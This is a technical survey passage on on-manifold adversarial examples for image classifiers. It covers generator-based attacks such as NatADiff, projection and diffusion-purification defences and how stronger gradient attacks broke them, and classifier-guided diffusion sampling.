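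For handwritten digits, the latent code had 64 numbers. The prediction changed at an average distance from the original code of 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.7% accuracy. Both distances are short, since two random codes are about 11.3 apart. Across 80 classifiers, higher accuracy correlated with longer distances, which is consistent with the link between on-manifold errors and generalization found in the experiments with letters.

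However, these distances do not measure how often a classifier makes errors. The search runs until the prediction changes, so its success rate is not meaningful. Even with a perfect classifier, it would return an image once the digit itself had changed. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small latent change preserves the true label, but acknowledge that larger changes sometimes do not. In their pilot study, participants judged that 88% of the images for the random forest and 71% of those for the neural network looked handwritten. The questionnaire covered handwriting and similarity to the original, but not which digit the image showed.

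Stutz and colleagues keep the label fixed by giving each class its own generator. They also searched for errors on images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces. For these images, each generator is a VAE-GAN, which combines a GAN with a compression network. Its latent code has ten numbers, and the search can change each by at most 0.3. Typical results are an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. As with the FONTS letters, such errors were harder to find than regular adversarial examples. The label is reliable only to the extent that each generator produces only images of its own class.

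Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had people check the labels. An unrestricted adversarial example, in their definition, is any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from a person, however far it lies from existing images. Their generator g takes a latent code z and a class s to draw. To make the classifier f output a wrong class t, they minimize

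−ln f(t | g(z, s)) − λ₂ ln c(s | g(z, s)) + λ₁ D(z, z₀).

The first term rewards the wrong label. The second requires another classifier c to recognize the intended class s. The last term is zero near a random starting code z₀ and grows with distance from it, so different starts lead to different images.

Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then labelled or rejected each image, and their majority vote decided the outcome. On ordinary handwritten digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time. The table shows the results for adversarially trained classifiers and for certified ones, which have a proven limit on the harm from small pixel changes.

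| Classifier and task | Normal accuracy | Success of pixel attack | Generated images that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained, house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained, male or female faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| First certified classifier, handwritten digits | 95.8% | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
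| Second certified classifier, handwritten digits | 98.2% | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |

A generated image counts as a successful attack if the classifier mislabels it and most workers label it as the intended class. The results show that protection against small pixel changes does not extend to realistic images generated from scratch. The certificates remain valid because they do not cover such images.

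The last two columns measure different things. The pixel attack's rate is the share of existing images that it can turn into errors. For the certified classifiers, Song and colleagues asked the workers only about images that had already fooled the classifier. The 88.8% figure is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended digit, so it does not measure how common errors are. For images meant to show a 1, the share was only 48.3% for one certified classifier and 57.3% for the other. In about half of those cases, the search had produced an image that most workers did not see as a 1.

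The generated digits were legible, but workers who saw one beside a real digit picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Song and colleagues took images that fooled the adversarially trained digit classifier, kept those with confirmed labels, and tested five other networks on them. Those networks classified between 77% and 95% of the images correctly. Most of these errors were therefore specific to the attacked network, whereas the ImageNet-A photographs fooled many networks.

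### Steering a diffusion model towards a second class

Collins and colleagues try to generate errors more like those in ImageNet-A. They build on AdvDiff, an earlier method by Dai and colleagues. Let y be the class that a diffusion model is asked to draw and ỹ the wrong class that the attacked classifier f should output. AdvDiff guides the sampling towards images with a high value of

p(x|y) · f(ỹ|x)ˢ,

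where s is the strength of the classifier's influence. This is a reward tilt with the generator's images of class y as the base distribution and ln f(ỹ|x) as the score. A person who wanted a picture of ỹ could use the same score in good faith. Here the prompt asks for something else, so a high score is an error as long as the generator follows the prompt.

Collins and colleagues found that AdvDiff's images hardly differ from those the diffusion model makes without the classifier. They explain that the nearest images the classifier mislabels usually differ imperceptibly from an ordinary image. The diffusion model steers sampling towards natural images while the classifier steers it towards the wrong label, and adding an invisible pixel pattern to an ordinary image achieves both.

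Their own method, NatADiff, averages the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image, because crops and rotations disrupt invisible patterns. During sampling it also adds noise back to the unfinished image and repeats the step, which lets the diffusion model correct unnatural details. Finally, it changes the request itself. Let v(prompt) be the direction in which a prompt moves the image. Leaving out the guidance strengths, NatADiff follows

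(1 − μ) · v(y) + μ · v(ỹ and y).

If y is "tiger" and ỹ is "toilet paper", setting μ = 0.2 gives 80% of the weight to "tiger" and 20% to "toilet paper and tiger". The aim is an image that still looks like a tiger to a person but has enough features of toilet paper to trigger a classifier's shortcuts.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 2,000 images for each test. They chose the wrong class either at random or by taking the one whose name was closest to y according to CLIP. If an image did not fool the attacked classifier, they increased the classifier's influence and tried again. The table gives their results for an attack on ResNet-50, with the results for the eight other classifiers averaged.

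| Images | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by eight other classifiers | FID to ImageNet-A | FID to ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 94.7 | 58.0 |
| Photographs with small pixel changes | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| AdvDiff, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 92.4 | 48.9 |
| AdvDiff, similar wrong class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 92.7 | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 77.3 | 66.5 |
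| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 95.9 | 51.4 |

NatADiff's errors transfer to other classifiers far more often than AdvDiff's, including to adversarially trained networks. But part of the transfer is probably not caused by the attack. Small pixel changes raise the other classifiers' error rate by less than two percentage points, so if AdvDiff mostly adds invisible changes to ordinary generated images, those changes cannot account for its 31% transfer rate.

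A more likely explanation is that the classifiers disagree with the prompt on about 30% of Stable Diffusion's images even without adversarial guidance. For example, the one-word prompt "crane" could produce a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. The comparison doesn't include unguided images, which would settle this. However, in a smaller test of NatADiff with weak classifier influence, the eight classifiers not under attack had error rates between 24% and 38%, whichever of three networks was the target. If this explanation is right, NatADiff adds about 20 percentage points of transfer with a random wrong class and about 25 with a similar one.

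Steering towards a second class accounts for only a small part of the gain. Without it (μ = 0), the average error rate over all nine classifiers was 52.1%, compared with 56.8% at μ = 0.2. The FID to ImageNet-A hardly changed, at 78.9 and 77.3. Removing the averaging over transformed copies had a somewhat larger effect, lowering the error rate to 48.7%. Raising μ to 0.5 increased the error rate to 69.5%, but some images then showed both objects or only the wrong one, in which case the classifier was right.

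Collins and colleagues kept μ at 0.2 for this reason and had 22 people judge 60 images each. The participants saw the intended class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%, which confirms that most of the images were genuine errors. However, the study covered 148 easily recognized classes, while the error rates in the table cover all 1,000. These include many similar dog breeds, and the researchers acknowledge that attacks with a similar wrong class can produce subtle confusions between them. If the prompt names one breed and the classifier answers with another, the generator may have drawn the wrong dog. Attacks with a random wrong class avoid most of this ambiguity, so their lower transfer rate is better evidence.

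### Whether a generated error is on the manifold

A better generator should eliminate errors caused by flaws in the generator, but not those caused by a shortcut in the scorer, because real photographs also contain the features the shortcut relies on. The experiments with learned generators produce both kinds of error.

Stutz and colleagues state that their face images are limited by how well their generators approximate the true manifold. On the FONTS letters, they were able to compare a learned generator with the true manifold. One search there ended in an irregular "A" that the drawing program would not produce. A search may favour such flaws because the classifier never trained on them.

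Collins and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used NatADiff to attack ViT-H, the strongest classifier in their tests, with randomly chosen wrong classes as targets. The resulting images had visible artefacts and the worst quality scores of any NatADiff run, yet they fooled the other eight classifiers 70% of the time, more than any other set. Collins and colleagues conclude that the artefacts inflated the success rate. Images that fool several classifiers therefore show that the classifiers share a weakness, but it may be a weakness to damaged images.

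Invisible patterns can make a generated image unnatural too. Stable Diffusion's latent code for a full-size image has 16,384 numbers, compared with ten for the generators of Stutz and colleagues, so it probably leaves much more room for changes that nobody can see. Cropping, rotating and removing the colour can test whether an attack depends on such changes. After these transformations, ResNet-50's error rate on AdvDiff images with a random wrong class fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, close to the rate of the other classifiers. The attack had lost almost all of its extra effect on ResNet-50, which is consistent with a fragile pixel pattern. The error rate for NatADiff fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%. This suggests that its images contain sturdier features of the wrong class, although the method also optimizes them to survive similar transformations.

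Human labels establish what an image shows, which we need to know before calling the classifier wrong, and a side-by-side comparison with real images can expose visible flaws. Neither can reveal an invisible pattern, because a person sees the same tiger with or without it.

FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot evaluate a single image. It also depends heavily on how many images each collection contains. With the same settings, the FID between NatADiff's images and ImageNet-A was 77.3 for 2,000 images and 212.0 for 150. In the table, AdvDiff's generated images are closer to ordinary ImageNet photographs than the unaltered photographs are, and a difference in the number of images could explain this.

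Collins and colleagues' claim that NatADiff comes closer to natural errors than AdvDiff is also only partly true. NatADiff was closer for all three attacked networks when the attacks targeted random wrong classes, but farther away for two of the three when they targeted classes similar to the correct one. DiffAttack, which alters real photographs, matched NatADiff's best result, with a distance of 76.8 from ImageNet-A. The researchers attribute such results to source photographs that were already close to ImageNet-A, but in their table those photographs are 94.7 away.

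Researchers can test a suspected shortcut more directly by looking for it in real photographs. If generated images suggest that snowbanks cause a classifier to predict "snowplow", a researcher can collect photographs of other vehicles beside snowbanks and count the errors. One study did this for "hummingbird" using Flickr photographs of feeders without birds, so its result does not depend on the quality of an image generator.

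## Defences that project inputs onto a learned manifold

Some defences against adversarial examples apply the realism constraint directly, by projecting each input onto a generator's outputs before they classify it. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, call the basic procedure "invert and classify". For a generator G, a classifier C and an input x, it works as follows:

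1. Search by gradient descent for the latent code z* whose image G(z*) is closest to x.
2. Reject x as unnatural if the distance between G(z*) and x is η or more.
3. Otherwise, output C(G(z*)).

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) explain the reasoning behind these defences in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. If the classifier is right about every point on the manifold, then any input it gets wrong must lie off the manifold, and moving that input back should correct the label. The defence therefore assumes that the classifier makes no errors on the generator's own outputs. A photograph of a feeder with no bird could get through this defence, because the reconstruction would still show an empty feeder and the classifier would still answer "hummingbird". Even a perfect projection would not change inputs found by an optimizer that searches over latent codes,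 because those inputs are already on the learned manifold.

MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN put the idea into practice in 2017 and 2018. MagNet cleans its inputs with a differentiable step, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon broke the defence. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but it dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients fade as they pass back through such a long computation.

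Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided the difficulty of computing gradients through the projection with a method called BPDA. They ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if the projection had left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps the attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. This shows that the original test was weak, but it is little evidence about errors on the manifold, because the attack could change pixels without staying on the manifold.

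### Two attacks on Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, projects handwritten digits onto the outputs of a GAN. They claimed 96% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues first looked for errors among the generator's own images. For each digit x they minimized

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and c balances the two aims. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on ordinary digits, but the search succeeded every time. The errors were 2.1 away from the original digits on average, compared with 1.45 for an attack that could change any pixel. Restricting the search to the generator's images therefore made the necessary change only about half as large again.

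A perfect projection would return these images unchanged, because the generator can already make them. Defense-GAN changed them because its gradient descent starts from random codes and ends near the best code without reaching it. The classifier then usually gave the right label. The attack looked for small changes, so the images it found were probably just past the classifier's boundary, where a slightly different reconstruction gets the right label again. The inexact projection therefore protected the classifier better than an exact one would have. Samangouei and colleagues had noted that more search steps can lower accuracy, because a thorough search also reconstructs the adversarial change.

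Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA against the real Defense-GAN system and cut its accuracy to 55%. This second attack was not restricted to images the generator could produce, so it left open whether on-manifold adversarial examples could fool Defense-GAN in practice.

Jalal and colleagues settled this by looking for errors that survive an inexact reconstruction. For a digit x with label y, they solved

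max over z of the average of L(C(G(z) + σu), y), with ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051.

Here u is a random vector of length 1, σ is the distance moved along it, and L is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong label beats the right one. Each step averaged L over 100 random directions. An image therefore gets a high average only if the classifier also mislabels most of the images close to it, so projecting it to a nearby point no longer helps.

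This attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, where the projection takes 20,000 steps. The original settings take only 200 steps, so the reconstructions vary more from run to run. With those settings, trying several larger values of σ for each image cut the accuracy to 5%.

Every image in this attack came from the generator, so the failure comes from errors on the learned manifold. The number of images that were clear errors is less certain. The limit of 0.0051 per pixel corresponds to a total distance of 4.0, nearly three times the distance needed to fool the unprotected classifier. Neither paper reports having people label the altered digits, some of which may really have changed shape.

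### Pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues also asked how much any attack could change the output of such a defence. They look for two latent codes with similar images and different labels:

max over z, z′ of L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε,

where L now measures how much the two outputs disagree.

If a real image x and an altered version x′ at most ε away both pass the rejection test, the defence replaces them with G(z) and G(z′), each less than η from its input. By the triangle inequality, G(z) and G(z′) are at most 2η + ε apart. If V* is the largest disagreement among all pairs of generated images within that distance, no such attack can change the defence's output by more than V*. This holds even when gradient descent finds a poor code, because the argument requires only that the code pass the rejection test.

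A large V* does not prove that an attack exists, because the pair that produces it can lie far from any real image. V* also measures only whether the labels in a pair agree, so it can be small even when they are wrong. If a classifier labels two similar pictures of empty feeders "hummingbird", both labels are wrong, but the pair does not raise V*. A gradient search may also miss the worst pair and so underestimate V*.

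The remedy is to train the classifier on these pairs. For MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started with an adversarially trained classifier. They searched for 50 pairs, took one small training step to reduce the disagreement, and continued ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated this cycle about ten times. Using too many pairs could make the classifier fit flaws in the generator's images until it did no better than guessing on real digits. The table shows accuracy on real test digits under attack, for two limits on the total size of the change.

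| Training method | Changes up to 1.5 | Changes up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Adversarial training plus latent pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The gain comes from changing the scorer. The generator supplies training examples, much as the drawing program did in on-manifold adversarial training on the FONTS letters.

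The figure for larger changes is suspiciously good. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy by 14 and 22 percentage points for the other two classifiers but by only 1 for this one, although it was trained only on changes up to 1.5. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs that an attack is missing errors that exist. The table reports only the usual attack by repeated gradient steps, so a stronger one might lower both figures.

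Jalal and colleagues also tested a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Their search found pairs within its distance limit 93% of the time, and 57% of those pairs received different labels. The faces tended to mix features of both classes and to differ in small details such as facial hair, so many of these errors may be borderline, like those in the Squiggles experiment. After training on such pairs, a new search produced different labels in 22% of cases. Replacing unaltered photographs with their reconstructions lowered the original classifier's accuracy from 97% to 84%.

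### Gaps between classes

Jang and colleagues raise a different objection, about the shape of the set of images a generator can produce. A GAN usually draws its latent codes from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers one connected region. A continuous generator can stretch and fold this region but cannot split it into separate pieces. If natural images of birds and of bicycles form two separate pieces, a generator that covers both must also produce images in the gap between them, which show neither a bird nor a bicycle.

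Their theorem assumes that the latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, that the true manifold has n_X separate pieces, and that these pieces are far apart compared with the noise in the data. If n_Z is smaller than n_X, there is a density threshold for which the region where the generator's density exceeds it and the region where the data's density exceeds it have different numbers of pieces. Some points therefore have a density above the threshold under the generator but below it under the data distribution, and a projection can return one of these points.

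Jang and colleagues experimented with points in a plane, arranged as two half-moons, three spirals or two circles. They moved points off these curves by a distance of 0.2 and projected them back.

| Mean distance from the original point | Half-moons | Spirals | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After projection, one Gaussian too few | 0.65 | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| After projection, one Gaussian per class | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

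Projecting the points with one Gaussian too few was worse than leaving them alone. Some searches started near the wrong curve and got stuck there, while others ended in a gap. Giving each class its own Gaussian cut the error by more than two thirds. Part of this gain probably came from better starting points, because this version also started a search on each curve.

A better generator can remove this problem, and using one generator per class would avoid it. An image in the gap has no clear label, so it does not count as an on-manifold adversarial example. The theorem also assumes that classes are separate, which is doubtful for handwritten digits, since a 5 can gradually become a 6.

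### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models made projection defences popular again. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which does not search for the nearest image. It first mixes the input with random noise,

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where a smaller α means more noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The paper proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. But noise also hides what the picture shows, so DiffPure needs enough of it to drown the attack and little enough to keep the object recognizable.

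On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data. They also compared purifiers on detecting glasses in photos of faces. A compression network had 99.4% accuracy on unaltered faces but fell to 0% under attack. The best GAN method fell from 94.0% to 75.0%, and DiffPure fell from 93.8% to 90.6%. As with Defense-GAN, looser reconstruction seemed to give more protection.

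Much of DiffPure's protection disappeared when researchers improved the attacks. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so the original test used an approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed gradients through a shortened denoising process and cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and found almost the same accuracy.

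GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% in Lee and Kim's test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA had worked so poorly because it assumes a purifier's output is close to its input, which is roughly true of JPEG compression but false for diffusion purifiers. In all these retests, the defences and the limit on pixel changes stayed the same and only the search for adversarial examples improved, so the drops reflect weak earlier testing.

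The next problem for attackers was that DiffPure adds fresh noise every time, so they have to prepare one image that works for many random draws. The standard solution is to average the gradient over several draws. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for a particular draw. They then repeated the test with an attacker who knows the draw.

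| Test of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, gradients through a shortened process | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, full gradients | 45.8% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, unknown draw | 71.9% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, unknown draw, averaged gradients | 59.3% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, known draw | 23.7% |

On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when the attacker knew the random draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with the same kind of test. Yuezhang and Wei quote an accuracy of 16.8% for that earlier test.

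A real attacker usually cannot know the random draw, so these low figures show how much purification achieves without help from chance. But an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly does not need to know it. If the system gets an altered image wrong in 20% of draws, ten submissions have an 89% chance of producing at least one error. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticize tests that purify each image only once. An optimizer that scores the same image many times and keeps the highest result has the same advantage as this attacker.

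Good tests still require a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier left its accuracy at 69%, higher than without an attack, because the gradients were useless. A second attack ran for two days on two A100 processors, started from only 64 images, and gave an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients using memory that does not grow with the number of purification steps. But *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new purifier and follows Lee and Kim's protocol, still uses approximate gradients where exact ones are too demanding to compute.

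In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested purifiers for AI agents that view web pages as images. Its attack used exact gradients for most of the defences, but running it longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points. With pixel changes of up to 128/255, two purifiers were still 30% and 35% accurate. Changes that large can turn an entire page grey, so if these accuracies are better than guessing, the attack did not find the most damaging changes.

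### What purification removes and what it keeps

Yuezhang and Wei also show that purification does not restore the original image. Under one standard attack, the altered images were 1.08 away from the clean ones before purification and 3.64 away afterwards. But for a fixed random draw, the purifier moves all slightly altered versions of an image to almost the same place. A cloud of such versions shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so a typical change was only about a quarter as large when it reached the classifier.

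The classifier's sensitivity then determines how much accuracy is left. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a change it takes to fool the classifier on each image. From this and the shrinkage, they predicted 26.0% accuracy for the purifier that scored 23.7%. Stronger shrinkage protects better. The best purifier in their comparison reduced changes to 18% of their size and kept 43.0% accuracy against an attacker who knew the draw. The adversarially trained classifier kept 65.2%, but against a different attack.

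The shrinkage is not the same in every direction. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, one denoising step of size h multiplies a change by

1 − h/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the data in the direction of the change. Natural images vary a lot along the manifold and very little across it. With h = 0.009, a change across the manifold, where the variance might be 0.01, shrinks to 10% of its size. A change along the manifold, where the variance might be 1, keeps 99.1%. Yuezhang and Wei derived the same pattern for diffusion models under simplifying assumptions. Their measurements agreed: random changes shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as what remained lay increasingly along the manifold.

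This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect on-manifold errors to survive purification. The *DiffBreak* attack gives some experimental support. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes, limited by how similar the result looks to the original rather than by a fixed amount per pixel. *TARO* (2026) describes such changes as closer to natural image statistics and therefore hard for a denoiser to remove. In its tests on CIFAR-10, two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under this attack.

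An image can be closer to natural statistics and still lie off the manifold. *TARO*'s own purifier remained substantially more accurate under the same attack, so at least part of the weakness lies in the standard purifiers. Kassis and colleagues also prove that gradient attacks on these defences effectively target the diffusion model rather than the classifier. If an attack makes the purifier turn an image of a cat into a realistic image of a dog, "dog" is the correct label for the purified image, and the error is in the projection. Defense-GAN provides clearer evidence of on-manifold errors because the attack that defeated it used only images from the defence's own generator.

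## Classifier-guided diffusion and plausible images of the wrong class

Purification uses a diffusion model to clean an image before a classifier labels it. In classifier guidance, the classifier helps generate the image, so its errors can determine what the image shows.

A diffusion model trains on the same mixture of image and noise that DiffPure uses. At noise level t, a photograph x₀ becomes

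xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · noise, with σₜ = √(1 − αₜ),

where αₜ falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. A network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for perhaps 50 to 250 steps.

### The image term and the class term

The predicted noise, divided by −σₜ, also estimates ∇ log p(xₜ), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. A sampler that follows this direction ends at some natural image. To get an image of class y, it has to follow ∇ log p(xₜ|y) instead, which Bayes' rule splits into two terms:

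∇ log p(xₜ|y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y|xₜ).

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which favors realistic images, and the scorer supplies the second, which favors images it assigns to class y. Developers usually multiply the second term by a strength s, which is equivalent to replacing p(y|x) with p(y|x)ˢ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an unguided model makes ten other blue birds for every indigo bird. The classifier assigns the indigo bird class a probability of 0.9 for indigo birds, 0.99 for one in 100 of the other birds, and 0.3 for the rest. With exact sampling, guidance would raise the share of indigo birds from 9% to 23% at s = 1 and 84% at s = 6. The share would then fall to 60% at s = 20 and 8% at s = 50, although every image would still be a realistic bird.

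Real samplers are not exact, and a strong class term can overpower the image term and push the result off the manifold. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, call a collapsed or distorted image a catastrophic failure, and a realistic image that misses the target class a graceful one. They consider a model more dependable if its worst failures are graceful, because it still produces plausible images. But someone who asks for an indigo bird and does not know birds well will notice a distorted image, yet may accept a realistic picture of the wrong species.

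### Guidance with an off-the-shelf classifier

The class term needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol, whose 2021 paper made classifier guidance popular, trained one on photographs at every noise level. Training-free guidance avoids this work by using a classifier that has only seen clean photographs. Each step goes as follows:

1. The diffusion network predicts the noise in xₜ, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ · predicted noise)/√αₜ.
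2. The classifier scores x̂₀, which gives a loss for the wanted class.
3. The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier and the diffusion network to xₜ.
4. The sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and adds a shift in the direction that lowers the loss.

The estimate x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. Early in sampling, these images vary widely, so their average is a blur. Training-free guidance scores this average, whereas an exact class term would score each possible image and then average the results. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *TFG* that the average can be a very improbable image, unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which makes the classifier's gradient unstable. A sampler can therefore end on the manifold after following gradients computed on images that were off it.

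Ye and colleagues compared five such methods on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 images for each of the ten labels. They tuned each method separately and evaluated the results with a different classifier. All five did much worse than guidance with trained components. Many images were highly unnatural when the guidance was strong, and many were unrelated to the label when it was weak.

Shen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. For comparison, they computed the loss on 100 real training photographs of the class. The loss during guidance swung up and down while the image was mostly noise, then dropped quickly. It reached a low level even in a run where the guidance failed to produce the requested bird.

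A single failed run doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a developer cannot use the guiding classifier's loss to tell success from failure. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to adversarial gradients, which lower the loss without moving the image towards the class. Regular adversarial examples work the same way, so this failure is stronger evidence about the pixel patterns that a realism constraint is supposed to prevent than about natural-looking errors.

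### Smoothing the classifier

Shen and colleagues prove that noise reduces this weakness. Take any loss ℓ between 0 and C, however abruptly it changes, and average it over noisy copies of the input:

ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + σₜ · noise).

The averaged loss changes by at most C√(2/π)/σₜ per unit of distance. For C = 1, the limit is 0.8 at σₜ = 1 and 8 at σₜ = 0.1. A classifier trained on noisy images learns roughly this kind of average, so a tiny input change cannot alter its output much. This protection is strongest early in sampling and fades as the noise disappears.

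The theorem limits how fast the loss can change, but it does not require the loss to be low on the right images. If a classifier labels every noisy copy of an image of a birdless feeder "hummingbird", the average over those copies is smooth but still wrong.

To compare the classifiers, the researchers started from a random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable for "goldfinch" or "cock". The noise-trained classifier produced patterns that resembled the birds, and an adversarially trained one produced much more vivid results.

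Averaging over enough noisy copies at every step would take too long, so Shen and colleagues average the gradient over ten transformed copies of x̂₀ instead. The transformations shift, resize and recolour the image or cut out parts of it. With this random augmentation, the ResNet-50's gradient began to show the bird's colour and shape. The time per diffusion step rose only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds.

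The researchers measured image quality only for augmentation combined with an adaptive step size. Compared with FreeDoM, the method they modified, the combination raised a CLIP-based score of how well ImageNet-style images match their text prompts from 25.9 to 27.7. For faces generated from text, it lowered the FID from 46.1 to 41.3. It is unknown how much of these gains comes from augmentation.

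The prompt test used one CLIP model for guidance and a larger one for judging, to avoid rewarding adversarial images. This guards against patterns that fool only one network, but the two models may make the same mistakes. None of the compared methods handled prompts that specified positions, such as "left to" or "below", and Shen and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of CLIP. A second CLIP model may therefore fail to penalize an image with realistic objects in the wrong places.

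### Robust classifiers as guides

Two studies compared ordinary classifiers with "robust" ones, meaning classifiers trained on the diffusion model's noise. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) used artificial pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. Both classifiers were over 99% accurate on clean pictures. On noisy pictures, the ordinary classifier got 26.65% right, barely better than guessing, while the robust one got 64.1% right.

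The researchers then generated 64 pictures with each setup. During sampling, the ordinary classifier's corrections pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next. As remedies, the researchers tried scoring the clean-image estimate and using Adam, a standard optimization method that keeps running averages of the gradient.

| Guiding classifier | Images it assigned to the wanted class | FID |
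|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | 96.88% | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 15.63% | 126.5 |
| Ordinary, scoring the clean-image estimate | 39.06% | 103.3 |
| Ordinary, with both remedies | 85.94% | 24.3 |
| Noise-trained, with both remedies | 78.13% | 34.5 |

Steadier gradients improved the images, but the first column does not show how many were correct. The same classifier guided the sampling and scored the results, so a successful attack on it would score just as well. The FID is an independent check, but a rough one with only 64 images.

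The follow-up, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), replaced Adam with a simple moving average of the gradients. On small photographs of faces, the stabilized ordinary classifier achieved a better FID than the noise-trained one when measured against only real photographs of the target class, "female". On larger faces, the guiding classifier assigned over 99% of 1,024 images to that class. The FID to real photographs of the class improved by 7.5, so at least some of the change did more than fool the classifier. But the researchers also observed that male faces changed only slightly, towards features that the classifier associates with women. Some of the 99% may therefore be realistic faces that most people would still call male, but no human judges checked the images.

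In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained a classifier on noisy images that they had altered with an adversarial attack. The attack could change each image by a total distance of 0.5 in up to seven steps, and it stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier. They used this classifier to guide an ImageNet diffusion model at 128 by 128 pixels and evaluated 50,000 images.

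| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones. Robust guidance made the images more realistic but less varied, and FID improved slightly overall.

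FID relies on the Inception classifier, and Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans had warned that following a classifier's gradient resembles an attack on Inception, which could improve FID without making the images look better. Kawar and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same class and starting noise, and collected 5,018 answers. People preferred the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. Among those who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust version in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary version in 31.5%.

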